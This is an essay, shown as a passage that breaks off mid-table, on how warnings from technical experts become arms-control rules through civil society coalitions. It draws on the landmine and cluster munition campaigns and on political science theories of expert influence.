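# How technical researchers' warnings become policy through civil society coalitions

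## The steps from an expert's warning to a rule

Rules on dangerous technologies often begin with warnings from people who know the technology first-hand, such as deminers, molecular biologists and engineers. These people seldom write laws or treaties, and governments can ignore them for years. In several well-documented cases, a warning gained influence only after organisations outside government campaigned on it. Political scientists and science communication researchers have studied how that happens, and their findings are now relevant to people who warn about advanced AI.

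The treaty against cluster munitions is a small, clear example. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and stay on the ground. Governments that owned the M85, an Israeli bomblet, held that no more than about 1 in 100 failed. Three people checked this at strike sites in southern Lebanon: Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer; Ove Dullum, chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment; and Grethe Østern of the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid. They found that around 10 in 100 had failed there, and reported this in *M85* (2007). After they presented the report in Vienna in December 2007 to delegates from 138 states working towards a treaty, governments that wanted to exempt such bomblets found it much harder to make their case.

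### The usual sequence

Most successful warnings pass through roughly the same steps. Somebody notices a danger and documents it. Organisations take up the finding, turn it into a demand and argue for it in a forum with the power to decide. If they win, a rule follows, and its supporters have to defend it or lose it.

People sometimes notice a problem because of where they happen to work. As civil wars ended in the late 1980s and early 1990s, aid organisations went into Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan to help with reconstruction and found mines in the fields. They began to compile casualty figures and maps of contaminated land, and this work made them the experts on the subject, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines*. Such records give outsiders something to check and build technical credibility, which is an audience's belief that a speaker knows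 the subject and reports it honestly. An audience may accept a speaker's knowledge but doubt their honesty, or the reverse. A manufacturer knows its own fuze better than anyone but has a product to sell, while diplomats may trust an aid worker's motives but doubt their grasp of ballistics. The M85 study had an advantage on both counts because a bomb disposal expert and a defence scientist signed it alongside a campaigner.

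The handoff happens when organisations that campaign for a rule take up an expert warning. For landmines, it dates roughly to October 1992, when six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. This was a civil society coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations that campaign for a shared demand. A coalition can reach governments in far more places than a handful of specialists. At the Vienna meeting in 2007, the Cluster Munition Coalition brought together organisations from more than 50 countries, according to Disarmament Insight (2007), a blog on disarmament diplomacy.

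A research finding doesn't determine which policy campaigners should demand. A 10 percent failure rate in cluster munitions could justify better fuzes, a legal limit on failures or a complete ban, and even allies can disagree about which to choose. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history of the treaty, the Cluster Munition Coalition's steering committee spent about five weeks in early 2007 arguing over the wording of its call. Some members wanted an explicit ban on all cluster munitions. Others feared that the coalition would lose credibility if it changed its message just as 46 states had accepted the old one.

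The form of the demand also affects who bears the burden of proof. If a draft treaty lists the weapons it will prohibit, campaigners have to prove harm for every item on the list. If it prohibits the whole category and leaves blank spaces for exceptions, the weapons' owners have to argue for each exception. The draft text for Vienna took the second form, which alarmed the governments that hoped to keep their newer bomblets. Landmine campaigners had achieved a similar reversal a decade earlier, when they pressed armies to show that mines were indispensable, not just useful.

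Countries can also leave a treaty after it takes effect. Between 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and Lithuania also left the one on cluster munitions. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that all five cited national security. Norwegian People's Aid responded by republishing the M85 study with its text unchanged. In the group's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), its secretary general, Raymond Johansen, rejected claims that newer bomblets had solved the problem. Johansen had helped to lead the Norwegian government's team at the 2007 conference that launched talks on the cluster munitions treaty.

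The steps can happen in a different order, and one can be skipped. The M85 study came after the demand for a ban. Østern had been considering such a study since at least May 2006, and wanted it to settle an argument already under way. Nobody could document victims of blinding laser weapons, because governments banned them in 1995 before any army had used them.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

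A good demand can still fail because of the forum that considers it. For inhumane weapons, the usual forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that 128 states have now ratified. It aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty is a general framework, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols, which states can add over time. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

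The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. A single country can therefore block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch explained in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). The rule has little legal basis. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out that the word "consensus" does not appear in that clause. The rules of procedure provide for votes on some matters, such as whether to overrule the president of a conference. But according to the United Nations summary record of the 2006 review conference, the parties had never taken a decision by vote.

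Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traced the parties' habit of deciding by consensus to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later delegates treated this as a precedent. In 1995 UN lawyers advised that this precedent created no rule and that the parties were free to choose another procedure. Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority, while keeping consensus as the aim. In November 2026 the parties were still working by consensus.

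Their meeting that month, on weapons that use AI to select and attack targets, showed the effect of this rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which does vote, had called by 164 to 6 for the CCW to finish its discussions "with a view to future negotiations", and many states came to Geneva wanting to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. "Protocol" became "instrument", the reference to binding force was removed, and on the last morning "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", reportedly because Russia would not accept the latter. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and bases part of the account on what delegates said in the corridors. The outcome is not in dispute. The conference extended discussions for two years without committing to binding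 rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

States that lose patience with the CCW can start a stand-alone treaty process, in which willing states negotiate outside the usual forum so that opponents cannot block them. Canada did this for landmines in October 1996, after CCW states had tightened the rules on mines but declined to ban them. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and the talks led to an agreed ban in only 15 months, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* (2010).

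The drawback of this speed is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all stayed out of the cluster munition talks. Rosert adds two arguments for negotiating with all states together: states comply more readily with rules they have accepted, and governments that hear the same arguments year after year sometimes shift. A treaty can still influence great powers that don't join it. After 1997 the United States largely kept to the ban on using and exporting anti-personnel mines without joining the treaty, though in November 2024 it decided to send mines to Ukraine. A rival process can also put pressure on the old forum. In November 2007, with the rival process under way, the CCW's members agreed on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions after refusing for more than a quarter of a century. The mandate was weak, and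 Borrie suggests that some of the states behind it mainly wanted to prevent defections to the stronger treaty.

### Four historical cases

Much of what is known about handoffs comes from four cases, which differ in who gave the warning and how far the campaigners got.

Surgeons, deminers and aid workers warned about landmines, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross campaigned to ban them. States adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997, and 122 of them signed it that December.

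Clearance specialists and human rights researchers documented the cluster bomblets that wars had left behind in places such as Laos, Kosovo and Lebanon, and the Cluster Munition Coalition campaigned for a ban. The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008, and 94 states signed it on the first day.

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, worked out safety recommendations the next year. Environmental groups and local critics mostly joined the debate afterwards. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded, but Congress never passed a law.

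Climate researchers warned from the 1970s onwards that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would heat the planet, and environmental organisations, many of them in the Climate Action Network, campaigned for emissions cuts. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but global emissions kept rising.

The campaigns over advanced AI that have emerged since 2023 are a fifth case, still unresolved. They overlap with the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but focus mostly on the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them.

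### What the evidence can and cannot show

Case histories supply most of the detail, and participants wrote many of them. Borrie's book is a good example because he is so open about his involvement. He recorded more than 90 interviews, with soldiers and diplomats as well as campaigners and survivors. He had also followed a decade of CCW talks as an insider, the states steering the new treaty had used him as a sounding board, and the Norwegian government paid for the research. His judgement that the M85 study "effectively won the burden of proof battle" is informed, but he wanted that side to win. The blog post from Vienna gives the same impression of the study, but Borrie had co-founded the blog, so the post is hardly independent evidence. Internal papers from the governments that changed their minds would be a better test.

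Interviews with campaigners alone are even weaker evidence of what works. The Harvard clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners for a guide whose stated aim was to bolster their efforts. The guide is a fair record of what campaigners believe, but it doesn't establish whether they are right, and the clinic interviewed none of the officials they had tried to persuade. Official documents establish the date and wording of a decision but usually leave out the reasons.

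A deeper problem is that people mostly write histories of campaigns that succeeded. If respected experts backed nine out of ten successful campaigns but also 90 out of 100 failed ones, campaigns would succeed at the same rate, 1 in 11, with or without expert backing. These numbers are invented, but nobody can rule out something like them by reading only about successful campaigns. The remedy is to compare successful campaigns with failed ones, but such comparisons usually cover few cases, and the cases differ in many ways. Failed campaigns also leave few records, and warnings that no organisation ever took up may leave almost none.

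Theories of how experts influence governments help researchers decide what to look for in this material. Most are flexible enough to fit a success once it has happened, so the useful ones also predict which warnings will fail. The public record on AI is large and very recent, but companies, campaigners and governments with a stake in the outcome produced much of it. Researchers can more easily learn from it who made a warning than whether the warning changed a decision.

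Surveys and experiments avoid several of these faults. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, perhaps the same warning from a scientist who calls for a policy and from one who does not, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is probably an effect of the message. But the researchers measure attitudes, such as trust in the speaker or support for a regulation, often minutes after people read the message. The respondents are members of the public, not delegates instructed by their governments, and a small rise in support may never affect a legislature. Experiments can therefore test whether a way of speaking makes experts more believable, but evidence that belief leads to law still has to come from the histories.

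## Theories of how expert knowledge reaches governments

Political scientists disagree about whether expert warnings need campaigners to become policy. Some describe a direct route, in which officials who don't understand a problem turn to specialists and adopt their view. Others give campaigners the main role and treat expert findings as one of several tools campaigners use. Still others see policymaking as a conflict and expect each side to have its own experts.

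### Experts whom officials consult

Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a journal issue on international cooperation, gave the standard description of the direct route from experts to governments. It describes an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts whom governments consult and who share causal beliefs, policy aims, standards for judging evidence and the values that make them want to act. Most professions don't meet this definition. Economists, for example, have methods in common but no joint policy goal, although a school of economists such as the Keynesians may have one. Interest groups also fall outside the definition, because their members share a goal but no agreed account of causes. In disputes over whaling, Haas counted the whale biologists as an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an economic interest group and the environmentalists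 as a lobby.

Experts can gain influence when officials face a problem whose causes they cannot judge for themselves, such as damage to the ozone layer. It often takes a crisis to make officials ask for help. The experts explain what causes the problem and what each option would probably do, which can change what officials think their country's interests are, as well as how they pursue them. Experts may then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view can outlast the crisis. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) cites Haas's work on the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and fill them with like-minded ecologists. None of these steps requires a campaign, so a warning could become policy without being handed to a civil society coalition.

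Haas made only modest claims about how often this happens. Earlier studies of American policy had found only "slight and transitory" influence by scientists, and he wrote that politics tends to settle an issue when experts split into factions. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who worked on the post-war economic settlement. They could agree only on matters outside the main political fights. Officials may also consult experts to get backing for a decision they have already made, and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. They may ask for probabilities and then use them to justify waiting, so that the problem falls to somebody else. Uncertainty can therefore lead officials to consult experts or give them an excuse to do nothing, so uncertainty alone does little to predict what they will do.

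It is also unclear how much the experts have to agree. Adler (1992) studied the American specialists whose ideas led to a treaty limiting missile defences, and concluded that they were several factions with common ground against shared rivals. If a loose alliance counts as a community, a historian can find one behind almost any successful policy. Haas offered a stricter test, in which members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on.

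### Campaigners who use expert findings

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave campaigners the main role in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They studied advocacy networks, in which activists, officials and others who share values work together and exchange information across borders. Scientists can belong to such a network, but its members don't need to agree on the science as Haas's experts do. Information is still very important to them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2000) report of a lecture by Sikkink. Campaigners can rarely force a powerful government to act, so they need facts that other people will repeat.

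Keck and Sikkink named four tactics. In information politics, a network gathers facts and testimony and gets them quickly to people who can use them. Symbolic politics uses an image, event or story to make a distant problem understandable. In leverage politics, a network wins over someone stronger, such as a donor government that can withhold aid. In accountability politics, campaigners hold a government to its own promises, as Soviet dissidents did with the human rights commitments their government made at Helsinki in 1975. Landmine campaigners combined statistics with victims' stories, and Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, credited this with much of governments' new attention to mines.

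A campaign's information has to be reliable enough to withstand checking but dramatic enough to attract attention, and Keck and Sikkink observed that these aims can conflict. A casualty estimate with every caveat attached is hard to use as a slogan, but opponents can use an inflated estimate to discredit the whole campaign. Experts are useful to a network partly because they know which figures will withstand checking.

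Some issues also suit campaigns better than others. Keck and Sikkink expected most success where vulnerable or innocent people suffer bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short, or where a law denies people equal opportunity. This could explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, organised by many of the same people, did not. Richard Price objected that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that governments have not banned. If he is right, a campaign's success depends less on the harm itself than on what campaigners can connect it to, such as the much older prohibition on poison.

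Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages. First, a few committed people, working through organisations, persuade some governments one by one. Many norms never reach a tipping point, but once enough governments have agreed for a norm to do so, others follow more quickly because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

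Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's clearest example of how a norm spreads. Campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, and afterwards some acted without it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states accept it, and that these must include some states whose refusal would defeat its purpose. Sixty states, roughly a third of the total, supported the landmine ban by May 1997, and France and Britain, which both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of that year.

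Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will. They also said little about how individual officials think. Borrie used the cluster munitions negotiations to test theories of this kind in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (2012). He sympathised with theories that stress norms and campaigners, but thought that even these had trouble explaining how so many policymakers changed their minds, some more than once.

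### Experts in rival camps

Haas's experts advise governments with some independence, whereas Paul Sabatier, a political scientist who worked mostly on domestic policy, saw experts as participants in policy disputes. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) summarised research on how governments use policy studies and concluded that people typically use them to support their own position or attack an opponent's. A single study rarely has a strong influence on a major decision, and when one does, it is usually an excellent study from a source that everyone respects. More often, findings accumulate over a decade or more and gradually change how officials see a problem.

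Sabatier's explanation was the advocacy coalition. His definition, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* reproduces, covers officials, interest group leaders, researchers and others who share basic values and a view of the problem, and who coordinate over time. An advocacy coalition is therefore broader than a civil society coalition and may have no name or membership list. Defence officials, manufacturers and sympathetic engineers could form one to oppose a weapons ban.

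Members of advocacy coalitions hold their beliefs in layers, according to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), with deep values at the base, then beliefs about the particular policy field, then narrower beliefs about details. They use all of these beliefs to filter new evidence. They also tend to think their opponents more wicked and powerful than they are, which researchers call the "devil shift". When a finding comes from the other side, they therefore suspect its author as well as doubt its content.

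Sabatier expected opposing coalitions to learn from each other when conflict was moderate, when both sides had to argue in a forum that followed professional standards, and when they could measure the problem with numbers that both accepted. A bomblet's failure rate might be such a number, if the two sides agreed on how to test for it. However, people may change their minds only about details. The International Public Policy Association reports that learning occurs within and between coalitions, but that research has not settled whether it changes their core beliefs.

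This view gives the public a smaller role than Keck and Sikkink's does. Sabatier accepted that large shifts in public opinion affect the general direction of policy. But disputes over air pollution in the 1980s concerned questions such as whether the American ozone standard should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million, and only specialists who stayed with the subject for years could influence the answers.

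### What makes advice usable

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, Cash and colleagues (2003) studied attempts to put research to use in areas such as farming, water management and air pollution. They found that research was more likely to influence decisions if the people concerned saw it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient research answers a question that decision-makers face. Credible research is scientifically adequate. This is a narrower idea than technical credibility because it concerns the evidence and not the speaker's honesty. Legitimate research comes from a process that people regard as fair to their values and interests.

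Improving one of these qualities often damages another. If researchers invite affected groups to help design a study, the groups may trust it more, but other scientists may suspect political interference. The M85 study was salient and credible, but a government that owned the bomblets could question its legitimacy because a campaigning organisation had helped write it.

Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), described four roles a scientist can choose. On cluster munitions, a pure scientist would publish the failure rates and leave others to use them. A science arbiter would answer factual questions from officials, such as how many bomblets fail on soft ground. An issue advocate would argue for a ban. An honest broker would set out the range of options, from better fuzes to a ban, with the likely results of each, and leave the choice to politicians.

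Pielke thought the first two roles worked well when people shared a goal and the facts were fairly certain. When values conflict or the uncertainty is large, a scientist who joins the debate has to choose between advocacy and brokering. He regarded open advocacy as legitimate but objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists claim that the facts alone require the policy they favour.

The usual objection is that no adviser is neutral. Haas held that specialists bring their own interpretations to the officials who consult them, and that political and social conditions affect all technical advice. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that professional training teaches values along with facts. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted anti-poverty work partly because they couldn't quantify many of its costs and benefits, and so couldn't justify it as good economics. An honest broker also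 has to decide which options to list, and a list that includes better fuzes and stricter limits on a weapon but leaves out a ban already favours the weapon's owners.

This is a good argument against trusting any one person to be neutral, and Pielke thought a committee with varied views could act as a broker more easily than an individual. But the roles still differ. Officials can check a broker's list for missing options, and they can distinguish a scientist who describes a ban and its costs from one who asks them to vote for it.

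### Where the theories disagree

Haas and Sabatier agree that divided experts seldom decide an issue, but they disagree about why experts divide. In Haas's account, unclear evidence splits the experts, and politicians then fight over the issue. Sabatier holds that the political conflict often comes first, when a rule threatens people's money or power and they look for experts who doubt the warning. A scientific dispute that began years before anyone proposed a rule is some evidence for Haas's explanation, while one that began shortly afterwards is some evidence for Sabatier's.

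Keck and Sikkink attach less importance to agreement among experts. Governments may act on survivors' testimony while specialists are still arguing about failure rates, and may ignore a unanimous report on a harm that nobody can see.

A more sceptical view is that states mostly follow their strategic interests and sign treaties that require little sacrifice. Rutherford accepted that this view could explain which states joined the landmine treaty, but not how landmines became an international issue. Haas also conceded that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve.

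Four predictions follow from these theories, and the historical cases could contradict any of them. Some cases are better tests than others. For example, Finnemore and Sikkink used the landmine case to suggest their threshold, so cluster munitions are a fairer test of it.

1. Where experts agree and officials are unsure what to do, governments will adopt most of what the experts recommend, with or without a campaign. The prediction fails if officials ignore a largely united body of experts for decades, or act only after campaigners force them to.

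2. When a proposed rule would impose heavy costs on an organised group, that group will put forward experts of its own, and new findings will change few minds unless both sides respect the source. It fails if the group accepts the original findings without a contest, or if a study by one side's members wins over the other side.

3. Campaigns that can point to identifiable victims and a short chain of causes will win rules more often than campaigns that have stronger expert agreement but no such victims. It fails if warnings about future harm succeed just as often. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers already counts against a strict version, although anyone could picture the injury.

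4. Once about a third of states accept a rule, including some that own the weapon or cause the pollution, the rest will join faster, even where nobody is campaigning at home. It fails if adoption slows down at that point or speeds up well before it. Signatures are enough to test this, but they don't show that governments have changed what they do.

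## Landmines and the experts who had handled them

Surgeons and deminers were the first experts to speak in the campaign against anti-personnel mines, describing the harm the mines did to people. Military officers joined several years later and said the mines were of little use to armies.

An anti-personnel mine is a small charge that explodes when somebody steps on it or touches a tripwire. Between 5 and 50 kilograms of pressure is usually enough, so a child can set one off. Mines stay dangerous after the soldiers have gone, and those from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya fifty years later.

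### From hospitals and minefields to a campaign

The first warnings were casualty records. According to Human Rights Watch's own history of the campaign, it published a report on civilian mine victims in El Salvador and Nicaragua in 1986 and, with Physicians for Human Rights, one on Cambodia in 1991. Also in 1991, as Rutherford relates, Eric Stover and Dan Charles reported that more than 30,000 of Cambodia's 8.5 million people were amputees. Medical staff also measured how much blood mine injuries required. B. Eshaya-Chauvin and R. M. Coupland found that Red Cross hospitals used 103.2 units for every 100 mine victims, compared with 44.9 for every 100 wounded patients overall.

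Some of the six organisations that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992 did this kind of work themselves. The Mines Advisory Group cleared mines, and Handicap International fitted artificial limbs. Warnings about landmines therefore often passed from an organisation's field staff to its own campaigners. The campaign called for a ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and for more money for clearance and for victims.

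In 1993, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*, the campaign's main reference book. Steve Goose, who had just joined Human Rights Watch from a staff job in the US Congress, drafted it. *Landmines* argued that war had changed because poorly funded armies and militias were fighting long civil wars and laying cheap mines where people lived and farmed, not on a defined battlefield. Better rules for professional soldiers would therefore miss most of the problem.

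Campaigners also argued from the laws of war, which forbid an attack that can be expected to harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. A mine may explode years after a commander orders it laid, so the commander cannot judge whether the harm will be proportionate. The argument depended on weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the campaigners were authorities only on civilian harm.

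In January 1994, the Red Cross invited governments' military experts to Geneva. They agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative, and blamed the casualties on irregular forces. The Red Cross still called for a total ban the next month. When the CCW's members met in 1995 and 1996 to review their rules on mines, most defence ministries wanted to keep the weapon, but few offered evidence that it worked. Many delegations wanted the rules to fit the mines they already made or owned. The review ended in May 1996 with modest new restrictions. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, later wrote in UNODA's *The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2019) that many people thought it had left the convention weaker.

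### The Red Cross study of 1996

While the review was under way, the Red Cross commissioned a study to check the military claim. Brigadier Patrick Blagden wrote most of it, and it was published as *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996). He had been a combat engineer and weapons researcher in the British Army and a defence industry executive, and he advised the United Nations on demining from 1992 to 1995. Geoffrey Best, a military historian, searched major military libraries for him and found almost nothing on what anti-personnel mines, as distinct from anti-tank mines, contributed to a battle. Neither historians nor armies seemed to have examined the question.

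Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to the border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. The list counts the Second World War twice, and more than half of the other entries are civil or guerrilla wars. Several of the cases are damaging to the idea of a minefield as a barrier:

- In Korea, Chinese troops regularly dug up mines that United Nations forces had laid and reused the explosives.
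- Rhodesia laid a 359-kilometre minefield against guerrillas, who got through it with shovels. The army had stopped watching its full length after a few months.
- South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia in 1988. It would have cost millions of rand, and an enemy could have driven round it in about half an hour.
- American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through Iraqi positions in 1991. One division did it in two.

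Blagden found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome of a war. At best they had marginal tactical value, and only when the front was fairly static, the war was short, and both armies had the discipline and resources to fence, watch and later clear their minefields. India and Pakistan came closest to meeting these conditions. They mapped their minefields and removed the mines soon after each war, with very few civilian casualties, but even in those wars the mines contributed only marginally to the result.

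The study also considered a compromise, mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Blagden and the officers he consulted expected armies to scatter these mines from aircraft or artillery in huge numbers, making them impossible to mark. Some would fail to self-destruct, and farmers would stay off the land whether the mines were live or not.

Eight serving and former officers from eight countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously agreed on the conclusions, each in a personal capacity. They wrote that the "limited military utility" of the mines was "far outweighed" by their humanitarian consequences, and called for a ban as a matter of the utmost urgency. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions. They included General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War, General Jacques Saulnier, a former head of the French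 joint chiefs of staff, and General Arturo Enrile, the serving chief of staff of the Philippine armed forces.

The Red Cross study offered much more evidence than defence ministries had, but it has weaknesses. The Red Cross had already called for a ban when it commissioned the study. It invited officers to add their names if they agreed, but had no list for those who disagreed. Of the 55 who signed, 19 came from Peru and Slovenia, and none from the United States, Russia or China. The Red Cross also printed an objection from Australia's defence minister to the study's account of Vietnam, which said that Australian engineers had recorded and fenced their minefields and cleared them before leaving.

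The test was also hard to pass, because few small weapons decide wars. Armies mostly made the more modest claim that mines bought time and saved some of their own soldiers. The literature barely mentions these mines, so the lack of a decisive example isn't strong evidence that they never helped. The conclusion that holds up best is the comparative one that General Sir Hugh Beach, a British engineer, had put to the House of Commons in 1995. He granted that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more useful, but thought this wasn't worth the human suffering.

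### Generals on both sides

American officers made a similar case to a much larger audience in a full-page open letter to President Clinton, which the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sponsored in the New York Times on 3 April 1996. Fourteen retired generals and one admiral signed it, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. The signatories included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, David Jones, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded US troops in Korea. In a passage that Human Rights Watch reproduced, they wrote that a ban would be "not only humane, but also militarily responsible", because other modern weapons could do the job.

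Aid workers could not have made this argument as effectively. If a surgeon said that mines were useless in battle, a defence ministry could reply that the surgeon had never defended a position. The generals had done so, and they had no obvious reason to want fewer weapons. People tend to believe speakers who argue against the expected interest of their own profession. Officers who called mines dispensable therefore had the technical credibility that campaigners lacked on this part of the legal argument.

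Rutherford saw a more practical benefit, political cover. A minister who supported a ban could point to Schwarzkopf when critics accused the government of leaving its troops unprotected. But Rutherford was also a participant, as a co-founder of the Landmine Survivors Network, and it is hard to find a minister who said that the generals had tipped the decision. The campaign's leaders otherwise avoided military questions, because they and their government allies feared that an argument about battlefields would send the subject back to forums that worked by consensus. They never denied that mines could protect a position or slow an enemy.

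The letter had a partial effect in Washington. Six weeks later Clinton announced a new policy, opening his *Remarks on the Antipersonnel Landmines Initiative* (1996) by thanking General Jones for coming. He called for a worldwide ban and ordered the armed forces to stop using mines that don't destroy themselves, except in Korea. But he let them keep self-destructing mines, which the signatories had also wanted to ban.

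In July 1997, 24 retired four-star generals took the other side. As two senators proposed to cut off money for laying new mines, the generals wrote to Clinton to defend self-destructing ones. *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land* (Kozaryn, 1997), a Pentagon news service story, lists among them John Vessey, another former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and six former commandants of the Marine Corps. They cited studies suggesting that casualties among American and allied troops might rise by as much as 35 percent without such mines. The serving chiefs had sent the Senate a similar letter eleven days earlier.

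The ban's supporters responded with evidence from army files. On the day of the 24 generals' letter, Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) presented a report based on 15 volumes of US Army documents on mine warfare, which described heavy losses among American troops from their own mines in Korea and Vietnam. The administration kept its position, and a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that a million soldiers faced each other across the Korean border and that mines would slow an attack until other weapons arrived. This resistance is roughly what Sabatier's theory predicts when a rule threatens an organised group.

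### From Ottawa to Oslo

The ban succeeded in a forum where the Pentagon had no veto. In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa for governments that supported a ban. Fifty states took part and 24 observed. In his closing speech Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to come back within fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. He had not warned most delegations. Williams remembers that campaigners were exuberant and that even some friendly governments felt shut out.

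Drafting meetings followed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels, and the final negotiation opened in Oslo in September 1997. Delegates could settle a disputed amendment by a vote, so the United States needed broad support for the changes it wanted. It asked for an exception for Korea and a new definition that would exempt the anti-personnel mines it packaged with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a later start date, tighter verification and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. When other states refused, it dropped its proposals and did not join the treaty.

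The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and it came into force on 1 March 1999. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they cannot exempt themselves from any clause.

### Why governments gave up the weapon

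The political scientist Richard Price attributed the result to what campaigners taught governments. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), he treated landmines as a hard case, because researchers usually assume that states work out their own interests when security is at stake. He argued that campaigners had changed those interests, partly by what he called grafting, or attaching a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Mines had been an ordinary weapon for decades, but campaigners connected them with the old rule that soldiers must spare civilians and with the taboo on poison gas and other weapons of mass destruction.

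Williams recalls that the campaign's members called mines "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion". They also said that mines had killed and injured more people than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons combined, and Blagden made a similar comparison in the Red Cross study. Once governments accepted the comparison, armies that wanted to keep mines had to justify them.

Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, disputed the case for banning mines as indiscriminate weapons. He argued that shells and bombs cannot tell a child from a soldier either, so mines were no more indiscriminate than weapons that nobody proposed to ban. Campaigners could fairly answer that a gunner chooses a target and when to fire, whereas a mine explodes when its victim triggers it. Sherman accepted that mines differed from other weapons in how long they remained dangerous.

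The rival explanation is that governments signed because mines mattered little to them. The pattern of signatures fits this well, since the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which had large armies or tense borders, did not sign. General Åke Sagrén said in 1994, while head of the Swedish army, that anti-personnel mines were not vital to Sweden's defence. And if Blagden's officers were right about the weapon, governments lost very little by giving it up.

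In 1994, however, most governments still considered mines useful, and their own experts unanimously called them irreplaceable. If states signed because they had come to believe mines were of little use, the officers' testimony is one plausible cause. The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they look. Campaigners made the weapon shameful while officers made it seem easy to give up, and the evidence doesn't separate the two effects. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that they seemed to need uncertainty about policy, a chance to recast the issue, ample resources and strong partners. Policy on landmines was uncertain because almost nobody had tested the military case for them.

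### Miscounted mines and injured deminers

The campaign's best-known numbers were its weakest evidence. In the mid-1990s the US State Department put the number of mines in the ground at between 80 and 110 million. By 1998 it had lowered this to between 59 and 69 million. Local estimates fell further:

| Place | Early estimate | Later estimate or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 35 million, then 10 million | 5 to 7 million. Even 10 million would have meant laying 3,000 a day for nine years. |
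| Kuwait | 9 million | About 1.7 million, after a survey |
| Angola | Many millions | A Red Cross deminer said the total implied four jumbo jets of mines a day for 20 years. |

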